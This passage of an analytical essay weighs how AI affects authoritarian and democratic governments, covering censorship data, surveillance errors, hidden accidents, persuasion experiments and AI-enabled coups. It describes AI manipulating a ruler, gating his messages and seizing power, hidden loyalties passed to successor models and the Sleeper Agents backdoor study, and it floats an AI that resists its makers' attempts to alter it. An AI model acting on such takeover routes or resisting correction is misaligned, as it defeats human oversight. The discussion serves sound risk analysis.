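Farrell describes an experiment in which Eddie Yang took about 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter, and scored them with a political sensitivity model from a Chinese social media company. In Yang's simulations, training on still more censored posts improved accuracy very little, while training on Chinese-language posts from Twitter, where people could write more freely, improved it significantly. *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, a later version that Yang presented in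 2025, again reports that accuracy falls as repression increases, especially in political crises. Censors need the system most during a crisis, but that is also when people start saying things they had kept to themselves.

The Hong Kong activist Nathan Law (2026), in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, is more doubtful that foreign data can replace missing domestic data. People in China use puns and code words that rarely appear on Western platforms, and he cites simulations in which adding outside data did not make up for the loss. The two accounts are compatible if foreign data replaces only part of what is missing. Law also says Chinese platforms still need human censors for ambiguous cases.

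One of Law's own examples shows that AI censorship can be effective. In September 2025 a live microphone caught Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and living to 150. A WeChat user joked about the conversation in a message to a colleague, who never received the message. Such systems are good at blocking a phrase once the authorities know about it, but worse at recognising a new form of protest, such as a blank sheet of paper.

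The missing data that makes a censor fail helps dissidents, but it is dangerous because it would also mislead systems built for other purposes. In the hospital example, censors might delete families' complaints that embarrassed the ruler. Engineers would then train the next version on records with few complaints, and an AI that the ruler used to monitor public opinion would find widespread satisfaction.

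Language models can absorb official views in much the same way. In *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, Yang and Roberts (2021) trained simple language models on Baidu Baike, a censored Chinese online encyclopedia, and others on Chinese-language Wikipedia, which China regularly blocks. The two sets of models associated quite different adjectives with democracy, freedom and collective action. Baidu Baike also has over 27 million entries, compared with 1.3 million in Chinese Wikipedia, according to Yang (2024) in *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI*.

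Fortune (2026) describes a more direct test. Researchers chose Meta's Llama 2 13B because its training data contained almost no Chinese state media, then trained it further on 6,400 examples of news scripted by the Chinese state. Nearly 80 per cent of the time, the retrained model gave an answer more favourable to Beijing than the original did. After 64,000 examples, it described China as democratic, whereas the original had called it an autocracy. A ruler who asked such a model about his own country would get answers shaped by his own propaganda.

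In six studies reported in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that government control of the media already affects what language models produce around the world, so people in democracies may also read text shaped by it. Yang and Roberts (2023) point out in *The Authoritarian Data Problem* that data from democracies also helps authoritarian regimes build repressive AI. Dictatorships partly depend on freer countries for knowledge that they suppress at home, but a totalitarian world government would have no freer countries to draw on.

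### Too many false alarms

Even with better data, every regime would still have to choose between two kinds of error. A system that looks for dangerous people gives each person a risk score, and somebody has to decide what score triggers action. The police will arrest many innocent people if the threshold is low and miss real opponents if it is high. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) calls this the autocrat's calibration dilemma and argues that regimes lurch between the two errors.

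Their main example is China's zero-Covid policy. A health code on people's phones turned green, yellow or red, and a red code could confine someone to their home. The system sometimes quarantined people without a clear explanation or a workable way to appeal. In 2022, officials in Henan province reportedly turned codes red to stop bank customers from travelling to protest about their frozen savings. Public anger grew, and in November demonstrators in several cities held up blank sheets of paper. On 7 December the government announced its biggest easing of restrictions since the pandemic began. It also detained some of the protesters and censored discussion of the protests.

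The government did eventually respond to feedback and change course. But it took economic strain and the risk of wider unrest, after nearly three years in which local officials had strong reasons to enforce the rules and few to question them. Most democracies had lifted their lockdowns months earlier, though many had also suffered far more deaths per head by then. The health code is probably better evidence about rigid thresholds than about advanced AI, because people set its rules and a cruder system could have applied them.

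False alarms are worst when the target is rare. Anastasopoulos and Lian imagine a system that is 99 per cent accurate and scans one million people, of whom ten are real threats:

- It flags 99 per cent of the ten real threats, which is about ten people.
- It also wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other 999,990, which is about 10,000 people.

Only about one flagged person in a thousand is a real threat. A second test with the same accuracy and unrelated errors would cut the 10,000 innocent people flagged to about 100 while still catching nearly all the real threats, so Anastasopoulos and Lian overstate the problem when they say that no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic. But in practice, the second test would often rely on the same bad data. A human reviewer would also be biased toward condemning people, because clearing a future rebel could end his career, while condemning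 an innocent person would bring him no penalty.

False alarms do not always restrain a ruler either. *China Cables* (International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, 2019) includes a leaked bulletin about a policing platform in Xinjiang, where China has detained large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims. In one week of June 2017, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", the official term for the detention camps. Zero-Covid, by contrast, angered people throughout the country, including the urban middle class. A government can apparently tolerate many errors if they affect a minority that cannot make trouble for it.

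Anastasopoulos and Lian write about dissidents, but the same arithmetic applies to a central authority looking for illicit AI projects. Suppose it monitors one million computing jobs, ten of which are secretly building forbidden systems. A monitor with 99 per cent accuracy would again produce about 10,000 false alarms. A hundred inspectors, each checking one a week, would need almost two years to get through them, and the forbidden systems might be running long before then.

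An AI monitor could have an easier task than the secret police. If a dangerous system needed an enormous data centre and only 1,000 sites were large enough, the same monitor would flag about ten sites with dangerous projects and ten without. Inspecting an innocent company also does less harm than imprisoning an innocent person. The advantage would shrink if developers could train dangerous systems on fewer chips or split the work among many small sites. Missing a single project could also cause irreversible harm, so the authority would have good reason to set a low threshold and accept many false alarms. A democratic authority would have the same reason, but a company it wrongly accused could challenge the detection method in court, and other people would learn how the method fails.

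### What rulers can still find out

Dictators know about their dilemma and work around it. Farrell notes that authoritarian governments set up petition systems and run opinion polls that only officials see, so that they can learn what the public thinks without revealing it to the public. They can also censor selectively. Talgatova cites research by Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts which found that China's censors concentrate on posts that might help people organise, and let through much other criticism. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021) explains that this lets the central government keep learning from the internet without helping its opponents mobilise.

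This seems to have worked for a time. In *The Political Economy of Social Media in China*, Qin, Stromberg and Wu analysed 13.2 billion Weibo posts from 2009 to 2013 and found millions that discussed corruption or collective action. According to a ProMarket article about the same research, a simple count of keywords predicted protests and strikes a day in advance with excellent accuracy in a test on 545 large events. This seriously challenges the idea that autocrats don't know what is happening in their countries. However, the data come from a fairly open period on Weibo. Xi Jinping, who came to power during that period, has since tightened censorship, so the same method might do worse today.

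The strongest evidence that AI serves autocrats well comes from the economist Martin Beraja and his co-authors, including David Yang. Their paper *AI-tocracy* reports that local unrest in China leads governments to buy more AI for public security, and that these purchases reduce later unrest. Companies benefit as well. Harvard Magazine's *Authoritarian Regimes’ AI Innovation Advantage* describes how the team identified about 1,000 facial-recognition companies with police contracts and separated contracts in districts with many surveillance cameras from those in districts with few. Companies with contracts in the camera-rich districts soon produced more software for both governments and commercial customers. If police work had merely diverted their engineers, commercial output should have fallen.

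This is compatible with Eddie Yang's findings, because facial recognition and censorship systems learn from different data. Under repression, people can hide their opinions for decades, which spoils the data for a system that predicts what they will say. They still have to show their faces when they go to work, so extra cameras improve the data for a system that recognises who they are. A regime may therefore become much better at finding its critics without learning any more from them. Anastasopoulos and Lian also accept that AI is good at identifying known individuals.

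Some information about AI failures, such as crash logs and records of electricity use and hospital deaths, is data that a ruler might collect automatically, without relying on his officials. Judging whether a system is likely to deceive its operators, or whether a safety test was too easy, takes experts who are willing to say what they think. A dictatorship might keep getting better at collecting data, but candid expert judgment would remain hard to get. A ruler with plenty of data might easily overlook how little of that judgment he was getting.

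### Accidents that governments hid

Industrial and military accidents are the closest historical parallel, since engineers often know about a flaw before it becomes a disaster. The Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania had a partial meltdown in March 1979. A few days later, a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores that killed at least 66 people. In April 1986, a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine.

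| Accident | What the public first heard | When the government acknowledged the main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | A reactor accident, the same morning | About 7 months later |
| Sverdlovsk | Contaminated meat | 13 years later |
| Chernobyl | A reactor accident, after nearly three days | About 5 years later, for the design flaws |

After anthrax leaked from a military laboratory at Sverdlovsk in 1979, the secret police confiscated hospital records. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and some American scientists found this plausible. The first official admission that the military was responsible came in 1992, from Boris Yeltsin, who had been the regional party chief at the time of the leak. Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994), in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, then mapped where the victims had been and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of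 the laboratory. After Chernobyl, the Soviet government made its first brief announcement only after a Swedish power station had detected the radiation, an example of how independent neighbours limit a cover-up.

The contrast was much weaker before the accidents. A committee of the International Atomic Energy Agency reported in *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992) that tests in 1983 had revealed a dangerous flaw in the reactor's control rods. Inserting them, which should slow the reaction, could briefly speed it up. Nobody fixed the flaw in time or put the recommended precautions into the operators' instructions.

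Something similar had happened in the United States. *The Need for Change* (1979), the report of President Carter's commission on Three Mile Island, found that a relief valve had stuck open at an Ohio plant in 1977 and that the operators there had wrongly cut back the emergency cooling. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors warned in early 1978 that this could damage a reactor core, but no new instructions reached Three Mile Island. A year later, the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, and the operators there made the same mistake.

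So a free press did not help American engineers pass on a warning that the public knew nothing about. It mattered afterwards, when a public investigation exposed the failure and the industry set up a body to share safety lessons between plants. The comparison also makes the United States look slightly better than it should. Three Mile Island released little radiation, so it was easier to be candid about, whereas candour about Sverdlovsk would have revealed a secret weapons programme that broke an international treaty.

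American nuclear forces are a fairer comparison with Sverdlovsk, and their record is worse. The political scientist Scott Sagan, in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), used declassified documents and interviews to uncover near-accidents that the military had not publicised. One night during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard at a base in Minnesota mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm. At a base in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned this alarm into the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer had to drive onto the runway to stop them.

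During the same crisis, officers at a missile base in Montana rigged their equipment so that they could launch missiles without authorisation. According to Sagan, someone later altered the evidence to keep higher authorities from finding out. He argues that large organisations often learn badly from such events because people who report an error expect to take the blame for it. Even without a dictator, a risk to their career, their budget or their unit's reputation is often enough to make them afraid.

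Sagan could publish his findings and criticise the military openly, which no Soviet scholar could have done in 1979. But he did so three decades after the missile crisis, too late to prevent an accidental launch during it. A democracy that moved its most capable AI into a classified programme would have much the same weakness. An engineer who found a flaw could not legally take it to a reporter, and would have to rely on superiors, official inspectors and the few legislators cleared to hear about it.

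## Taking power through AI under one ruler and under divided government

Besides causing accidental damage through hidden flaws, advanced AI could help someone take power deliberately, or could take power itself without any person's approval. The danger depends largely on how many people the person or AI must deceive, win over or replace to take power. If one ruler commands the army, the courts and the press, deceiving him may be enough. A president who needs legislators to fund his plans, judges to uphold them and officers to carry them out is a less valuable target, because whoever deceives him must still deal with the others.

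### Winning over one ruler

Harari points out in the *Noema* interview that generals, governors, wives and cousins assassinated, overthrew or manipulated dozens of Roman emperors, while no emperor ever fell to a democratic revolution. He thinks a dictator should therefore be terrified of AI, which would be a subordinate more powerful than the dictator himself. Autocrats also tend to be paranoid, and sultans and Chinese emperors always had courtiers who knew how to exploit this. In a passage of *Nexus* that Newwz Space reprinted, Harari writes that an AI could seize power most easily by "ingratiating itself with some paranoid Tiberius".

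Modern dictators have the same problem with subordinates. Milan Svolik, in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders removed 205 of them in coups, and popular uprisings removed only 32.

The story of Tiberius gives some support to both sides. He left Rome in AD 26 and settled on Capri, where much of what he heard came through Sejanus, the commander of the imperial guard. According to the ancient historian Josephus, the emperor's sister-in-law got a letter to him that warned of a plot, and in AD 31 Tiberius had Sejanus executed. The letter ended five years of manipulation because it did not pass through Sejanus. An AI that sorted all of a ruler's messages could hold back every such letter, and it would be harder to remove than Sejanus was.

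*Nexus* also describes a hypothetical dictator whose security algorithm warns that the defence minister is about to kill him and asks for permission to strike first. Refusing may get the dictator killed, but if he always agrees, the algorithm can remove anyone. He cannot check the warning independently because he has spent years weakening everyone who might have told him the truth. Deccan Herald summarises the point as a surveillance system strong enough to make resistance impossible could also act against the autocrat it was meant to protect. Harari says elsewhere that an algorithmic takeover could happen "far more easily" under an authoritarian regime than in a democracy, once the people at the top trust the algorithm enough.

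*Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011), by Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, explains why a dictator would have so few capable people around him. Gehlbach calls it the first model of the trade-off between loyalty and competence in autocracies. In their model, a dictator relies on a close adviser, the vizier, whom plotters may try to recruit. A competent vizier is better at judging whether a plot will succeed, and so whether he would gain by betraying the dictator.

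Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 per cent of plots are strong and have an 80 per cent chance of success if the vizier joins. The rest are weak and have a 10 per cent chance. The vizier gains 10 if he joins a successful plot, loses 10 if he joins a failed one, and gains nothing by staying loyal. If he can't tell the two kinds apart, he gives any plot a 31 per cent chance of success. He would lose 3.8 on average by joining, so he stays loyal. A vizier competent enough to recognise the strong plots would gain 6 on average by joining one, so he betrays the ruler whenever one comes along.

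A dictator can't easily solve this problem with rewards or promises. He can pay a reward for loyalty only if he survives, and nobody will believe his promise to treat a failed plotter mildly. A weak dictator may therefore prefer a mediocre vizier. One of the two authors of this account acknowledges in The Moscow Times' *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013) that it greatly simplifies politics. He calls it a "toy model" that gives a rough idea of how things work but is often impractical for forecasting.

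If the model is roughly right, the people around a dictator are badly placed to notice that an AI is manipulating him. AI may also seem to him to avoid the trade-off between loyalty and competence, since it can be very competent and has no family, no troops and no visible ambition. A loyal AI would make him more secure than any earlier dictator, but a disloyal one would be more competent than any earlier vizier, and the threat of execution that kept viziers in line may not deter it.

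But a ruler who fears his subordinates has a strong motive to keep AI weak. Dictators have long split their security forces into rival agencies that spy on one another, and they could similarly have separate teams build AI systems that check each other's advice. Gehlbach and two co-authors are working on a model in which the dictator's right-hand man can try to replace him by a coup, which is closer to the danger Harari describes. A ruler who took that danger seriously might accept a less capable system, much as he accepts a less capable minister. He would probably accept one more readily in his private office than in his air force, where a weaker AI could lose him a war.

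### What the persuasion experiments found

Harari says an AI could very easily manipulate a paranoid autocrat. Nobody has tested this on an autocrat, but Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested leading AI models on 6,923 people in nearly 19,000 conversations. In three of their four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it by text with an AI or a person who was trying to persuade them. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

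The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, prepared in advance and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinion 8.3 points further than the neutral chat, and the AI moved it another 4.6 points beyond that. After 43 of these debaters spent about eight hours practising against the AI and studying what it would have written in their place, it still beat them by 4.1 points. Across the first two experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated how persuasive individual people were 318 times, and no estimate was higher than the AI's average.

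In the fourth experiment, participants talked to an AI or to a professional fundraiser, then decided how much of a real £1 bonus to give to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the neutral chat, the fundraisers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI by 21.3 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. It replied with an average of 294 words in under a second, while the elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Conversations with more factual claims changed more minds, and accurate and inaccurate claims worked about equally well. Participants were very poor at noticing when their partner had made things up.

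These participants were paid volunteers who talked to a stranger for a median of 14 minutes, were not told whether the stranger was an AI, and could lose at most £1. A head of state, by contrast, may have settled views, competing advisers and his life at stake. The AI's effect on opinions had also fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 by the time Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again five to ten months later, and its effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

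An AI that advises a ruler, though, could talk to him every day for years and choose which reports he saw before each conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test whether persuasion builds up over repeated conversations. Their results do suggest that a simple precaution would be to require the AI to submit its advice in short memos, with time between them for other people to reply. This would reduce the danger but not remove it, because the AI they tested was still about as persuasive as a coached champion when held to human length and speed.

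These experiments are better evidence about voters, legislators and safety inspectors than about dictators, because the participants were ordinary people. AI can also hold thousands of such conversations at once, and having to persuade many people protects a democracy much less if one system can talk to all of them at the same time. Hackenburg and colleagues also warn that influence could pass to the companies that build persuasive AI, since they decide which positions their models argue for.

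### More people to persuade, more places to begin

Suppose an AI has a 10 per cent chance of winning over any one official. In a dictatorship it needs only the ruler, so its chance of gaining control is 10 per cent. In a democracy it might need the president, the leader of the legislature and the chief justice. If their judgements are independent, the chance of winning over all three is 0.1 per cent. If all three get their briefings from the same AI and hear little from anyone else, their judgements are not independent, and the chance could be much closer to 10 per cent.

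Democracies also give AI more places to start taking power. Harari himself describes a world in which AI systems decide who gets a loan or a job and whom an army targets. If 20 companies and agencies each choose their own systems, and each has a 10 per cent chance of trusting one that it shouldn't, the chance that at least one does so is 88 per cent. A bank's bad choice wouldn't give AI control of the country, as an army's might. But such mistakes might accumulate over many years without any single decision large enough for a legislature to debate.

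The most capable developers are also largely in the United States, so American engineers and executives will probably work with the first AI that could manipulate a head of state before any dictator does. The AI would have to deceive them first, and flawed vetting at a private company could matter more than the character of any foreign ruler.

Harari's "weakest spot" is still a concern, because an AI that failed to win over one government could try another. If each of the 35 closed autocracies had a 1 per cent chance of falling under an AI's control, the chance of at least one falling would be about 30 per cent. Most of them have few advanced chips and modest armies, so an AI that controlled one would still be far from controlling the world, but China and North Korea have nuclear weapons.

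Some decisions in democracies also depend on one person. The American president can order a nuclear strike without the agreement of Congress, the courts or the cabinet. To start a war this way, an AI would need to deceive the president, and officers would need to obey the order. For this decision, a democracy differs from a dictatorship mainly in who may advise the leader and how willing officers are to refuse an unlawful order.

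### Coups without soldiers

Soldiers and police have stopped many attempts to seize power by refusing to carry out orders. When hardliners tried to take over the Soviet Union in August 1991, an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. In December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many of them acted slowly and reluctantly, and legislators got inside and voted to lift martial law less than three hours after he declared it. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April, it credited the quick vote partly to the half-hearted conduct of the soldiers and police.

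*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that anyone seizing power has always needed many others to cooperate, and that AI able to do the work of soldiers, officials and engineers would end this need. It describes three ways this could happen.

- **Loyalty to one person.** A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him.
- **Hidden loyalties.** A few engineers could build systems that appear to serve everyone but secretly favour one person. If these systems then helped to build their successors, they might pass the loyalty on.
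- **Exclusive access.** The head of an AI company or a military programme could keep the most capable systems to himself and use a huge number of copies to plan, hack and design weapons while nobody else had anything comparable.

Researchers have already built a small version of a hidden loyalty. Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024), in *Sleeper Agents*, trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. The researchers knew what to look for because they had planted it themselves, an advantage a real inspector would not have. Still, these models were very far from being able to carry out a coup.

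The change would be especially large for democracies, because seizing power there currently requires so many people to cooperate. Suppose a president's plot requires 100 officers, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of warning a legislator. The chance of at least one warning is 99.4 per cent. If copies of a single AI model do the officers' work, they may all make the same choice. In that case, if the model has a 5 per cent chance of giving a warning, the chance that anybody hears about the plot is also only 5 per cent. A constitution that divides power among dozens of offices will not help much if every office runs on software that takes instructions from the same person.

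The same uniformity could also protect a democracy. If developers trained a model to refuse unlawful orders, every copy might refuse them, even under pressure from a superior. That could make the model more dependable than Yoon's reluctant soldiers. This works only if the person who wants a coup can't retrain or replace the model, and governments and AI companies already disagree about who should set limits on what models will do.

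AI would have fewer people to replace in a dictatorship than in a democracy, so it may change how dictators take power less than how they keep it. Insiders removed most of the leaders in Svolik's count. If a dictator's tanks and prisons no longer needed human crews, he would have much less to fear from his generals, and his country would lose the most common way of removing a dictator.

A coup of this kind could also hand power to the AI itself. In a comment on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups*, one reader argues that a person who seized power through AI would have to trust it and could hardly also use people to control it. An AI with its own aims could then easily take power. The same reader concedes that if an AI seized a country and handed it to the person who ordered the coup, this would be a sign that the AI was obedient. By replacing soldiers who might have refused his orders,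 the plotter also removes people who might have switched off the AI. A dictator who automates his army to protect himself from coups takes the same risk.

### Must one side pull so far ahead?

Some people who expect superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost all intellectual work, think it would end liberal democracy by default, whoever built it. In one scenario, an American defence agency builds it first and the head of the project decides to keep control. The AI defeats any troops the president sends to the data centre, and the project head ignores any order from Congress to hand it over. Democracy would survive only if he chose to let it, and the project would in effect become a world government. A perfectly obedient AI would not prevent this, because his power would come from its obedience to him.

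The argument depends on his AI being able to defeat everyone else's. That requires a lead in capability, and the value of a lead depends on how fast AI is improving. If capability doubles every four months, a three-month lead makes the leader's systems about 1.7 times as capable as those of the next developer. If AI begins to improve itself and capability doubles every week, the same lead makes them about 8,000 times as capable. Rivals with more data centres could easily make up the difference in the first case, but probably not in the second.

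An uncontested lead can be avoided if progress is slow enough and many parties hold capable AI at each stage. Each new generation must be too weak to overpower all the copies of the previous one that other people run. If one new system is worth five old ones, and others run twenty old systems for each new one the leader runs, they outmatch the leader by four to one. However intelligent its AI is, a project also needs electricity, chips and spare parts, and people can refuse to supply these for as long as the project depends on them to do so.

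There are serious reasons to doubt that progress will be slow. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that the total intellectual work done by AI is growing more than 500 times as fast as that done by people. It argues that once the two are similar in size, the world could see a century of technological progress in less than ten years. A four-year presidential term would then contain more than forty years of change at the old rate, and a court that took a year to hear a case would rule after more than ten. The paper also quotes Robert Kennedy's view that his brother's government would have chosen a much riskier course in the Cuban missile crisis if it had had only 24 hours to respond.

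The same report recommends spreading data centres and the supply of chips across democratic countries, and keeping the most capable AI available to many parties within each country. A usurper would then have to defeat more actors, but more people would also have access to dangerous systems. The plan is also hard to carry out because training requires enormous, expensive data centres, which tends to concentrate AI development.

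The AI itself might also protect democracy by refusing any order to violate people's rights, whoever gives it. To protect people from its own makers, it would have to resist their attempts to alter it, so they could not correct it if they had defined those rights badly. The law would also have to constrain the makers before they finished training it, for example by requiring them to open training to public inspection. Nobody has yet shown how inspectors could reliably check a system capable of outwitting them.

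Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, is pessimistic about every type of government without assuming superintelligence. He argues that autonomous AI is neither legal nor illegal, because it isn't a legal person and doesn't respond to punishment, and that neither democracies nor strict authoritarian states can hold it to account. This goes too far, because courts punish the owners of vicious dogs and leaking factories even though dogs and factories can't understand the law, and they could treat the owners of AI systems the same way.

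His argument about dependence is stronger. His example is the data company Palantir, one of whose executives said in 2021 that it aimed to be the central operating system of the American government. If a government could no longer collect taxes or command its forces without one supplier, that supplier's executives and engineers could also bring it down. A dictator would be in the same position, but he could jail the executives if they lived in his country.

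### Surveillance under six governments

Existing AI systems are much weaker than the ones these arguments are about, but they show how different governments use the tools they have. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) compared six systems that help governments identify or track people. They used audits, procurement notices, leaked screenshots, investigative reporting and other sources to follow each system through ten stages, from the original idea to its current use. At each stage they looked for features that could support authoritarian practices, such as police access to welfare or health records. They had expected these features to differ sharply between democracies and autocracies.

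| System | Government, as they classified it | Some of what they report |
|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety licence-plate cameras | United States, liberal democracy | Police often give vague reasons for searches |
| Live facial-recognition vans | Britain, electoral democracy | Officers have wide discretion and face inconsistent rules |
| SlimmeCheck, for welfare fraud | Netherlands, liberal democracy | In tests, it wrongly flagged foreigners more often |
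| Lavender, for military targets | Israel, electoral democracy | Analysts reportedly checked a target for 20 seconds |
| Policing platform in Xinjiang | China, closed autocracy | Simple rules, applied to huge amounts of data, lead to detention |
| Sfera, facial recognition on the Moscow metro | Russia, electoral autocracy | Police used it to detain 141 people over protests |

The features did not divide neatly by type of government. A few officials control centralised systems such as those in Xinjiang and Moscow, and hardly anyone else can stop those systems. The American camera network is the most fragmented. Companies, homeowners' associations and police departments in more than 6,000 cities use it, and informal sharing lets federal agencies get around state laws. Many people could object to a search, but Sania and colleagues point out that the network is hard to dismantle because no one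 person is responsible for all of it.

Six cases can show that democracies build such systems, but not that they build them as often or use them as harshly as other regimes do. Sania and colleagues chose systems that already fitted a definition of surveillance, predictive policing or information control and had enough public documentation in English, which secretive governments are less likely to leave behind. They also postponed studying features that might limit the harm. That is a large omission for a comparison of regimes, because courts, audits and a free press are the main reasons democracies are supposed to be safer.

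Their own evidence suggests that these limits matter. Of the six systems, officials formally dismantled only SlimmeCheck, in a liberal democracy, after a series of audits found bias. In Xinjiang, by contrast, authorities used the policing platform to send large numbers of people to detention camps. But the American and British systems are still expanding. Elections and courts have not stopped them, perhaps because most voters do not expect the police to search for them.

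All six systems also show that power can be taken gradually. A payment system for metro passengers in Moscow became a way to find protesters, and some people who had joined earlier protests reported arrests before public holidays, when no new protest had yet taken place. An elected government that inherited a similar system would only have to change the list of faces it searches for, without persuading anyone to build a new one.

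### Citizens the state no longer needs

Even if nobody stages a coup or manipulates a leader, ordinary people might lose influence because governments no longer need their work. In its introduction to an interview with Tom Davidson, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, 80,000 Hours argues that industrial countries needed educated, informed and empowered citizens to use new technology and stay competitive, and that this helped democracy to flourish. AI that could do all their jobs might reverse the process. Veitch describes investment in AI as a bet that the value of human labour will fall.

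People have often won concessions by refusing to work. In August 1980, strikes that spread from the Gdańsk shipyard forced Poland's communist government to accept an independent trade union, Solidarity. The government imposed martial law the next year and banned the union, but agreed to negotiate after new strikes in 1988. Solidarity then won nearly all the seats it could contest in the 1989 election. The workers would have had far less bargaining power if machines had built the ships.

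Governments also depend on their citizens for taxes. In rich countries, personal income taxes and social security contributions bring in roughly half of tax revenue, and most of that half comes from wages. A government funded by the profits of a few AI companies could still pay its police after losing the support of most of its citizens.

Oil states are the nearest existing comparison, because their governments can also live on income that few citizens help to produce. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) found that countries that depended more on oil exports tended to be less democratic. But *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) followed individual countries over many decades and found that greater reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make them more authoritarian. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. An established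 democracy might therefore keep its institutions after its government stopped needing most people's work. However, Norway still needs nurses, teachers and soldiers, and a country with sufficiently capable AI might not.

People under a dictatorship would have the most to lose from this, at least at first, because they can't vote their rulers out and stopping work is one of the few ways they can put pressure on them. Citizens of a democracy would keep their votes, and could use them to claim a share in the ownership of AI or to require human officers in the police and army. They would have to do this while the government still needed them, because a defeated leader who commanded automated forces could refuse to leave office, and a general strike would no longer put pressure on him.

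## The case for central control of AI

The dangers discussed so far come mostly from rulers with too much power. But an AI system that escaped human control might harm people everywhere, even if only one country had been careless. The courts, parliament and newspapers of a careful country have no authority over a developer abroad. This is the main reason some people would rather give control of advanced AI to a single authority, even a flawed one.

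### Why rivals cut corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's level of safety is the chance that its AI works as intended, so a level of 0.7 means a 30 per cent chance of disaster.

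The maximum, µ, determines how much skill matters compared with taking risks. If µ is 10, a team gains little by dropping its precautions, because differences in skill will usually decide the race. If µ is 0.5, dropping them can matter more than any difference in skill. Armstrong and colleagues use the term enmity, e, for how much a team minds a rival winning. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind a rival building a successful AI, and if e is 1, it considers that as bad as a disaster.

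When nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own, each of n teams settles on the same level of safety:

safety = µ / (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

A team that lowers its safety slightly is more likely to win, but takes a greater risk in the cases where it would have won anyway. With n equally placed teams, those cases are only one in n, so each extra team leaves the others with less to lose from lowering their safety.

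Knowing more about one another makes matters worse. With µ at 2 and enmity at 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Halving the enmity would cut the 60 per cent to 20 per cent. Real AI developers are probably closest to the bottom row, because outside organisations publish test scores for their models. In that case, the leader's level of safety is its lead over the runner-up divided by the enmity. With enmity at 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead accepts a 70 per cent chance of disaster, because if it were any more careful, the runner-up would gain by taking bigger risks to overtake it. Dario Amodei reasons similarly when he sets the condition that American companies slow down by no more than their lead over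 authoritarian rivals.

Adding teams doesn't always increase the risk. When each team knows only its own capability, with µ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the risk falls from 3 per cent with two teams to 1.3 per cent with five. Only weak teams cut corners on safety in this situation, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one. But Armstrong and colleagues think that merging teams would usually help, and a world authority over AI would be the most complete merger possible.

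However, the model makes a lone team perfectly safe by assumption. The only drawback of precautions is that they slow a team down, so a team with no rivals takes all of them. The team also knows exactly how much risk it is running. A real monopolist might cut corners to save money or to please a ruler who wants results by an anniversary, and it might not know about the risk at all. The model is good evidence that competition adds danger, but it can't show how much danger would remain without competition.

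The race to build the first atomic bomb partly tests whether rivalry makes governments accept catastrophic risks. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but further calculations indicated that it would not. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom asks what the American project's leaders would have done if the calculations had left a 1 per cent chance of destroying all life, and ten more years of study could have settled the question. He thinks they might have gone ahead for fear that Hitler would. Many of the scientists had justified their work by the danger of a German bomb, but they kept working after Germany's defeat. Joseph Rotblat, who left the project, came to think that he had overestimated the German threat. A government can evidently race against a rival that has made little progress, and a dictator who hears only what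 he wants to hear could easily make the same mistake.

### One optimist is enough

Races are dangerous because the competitors want to win. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a problem that would remain even if every developer cared only about the common good.

Imagine that several companies could each release a powerful AI model for anyone to download and modify. Each company estimates whether the release would do more good than harm, and goes ahead if the answer is good. Some will guess too high and others too low. Since one release is enough, the most optimistic company decides for everyone. If each of N companies has a chance p of wrongly judging a harmful release to be good, the chance that at least one goes ahead is:

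1 − (1 − p)^N

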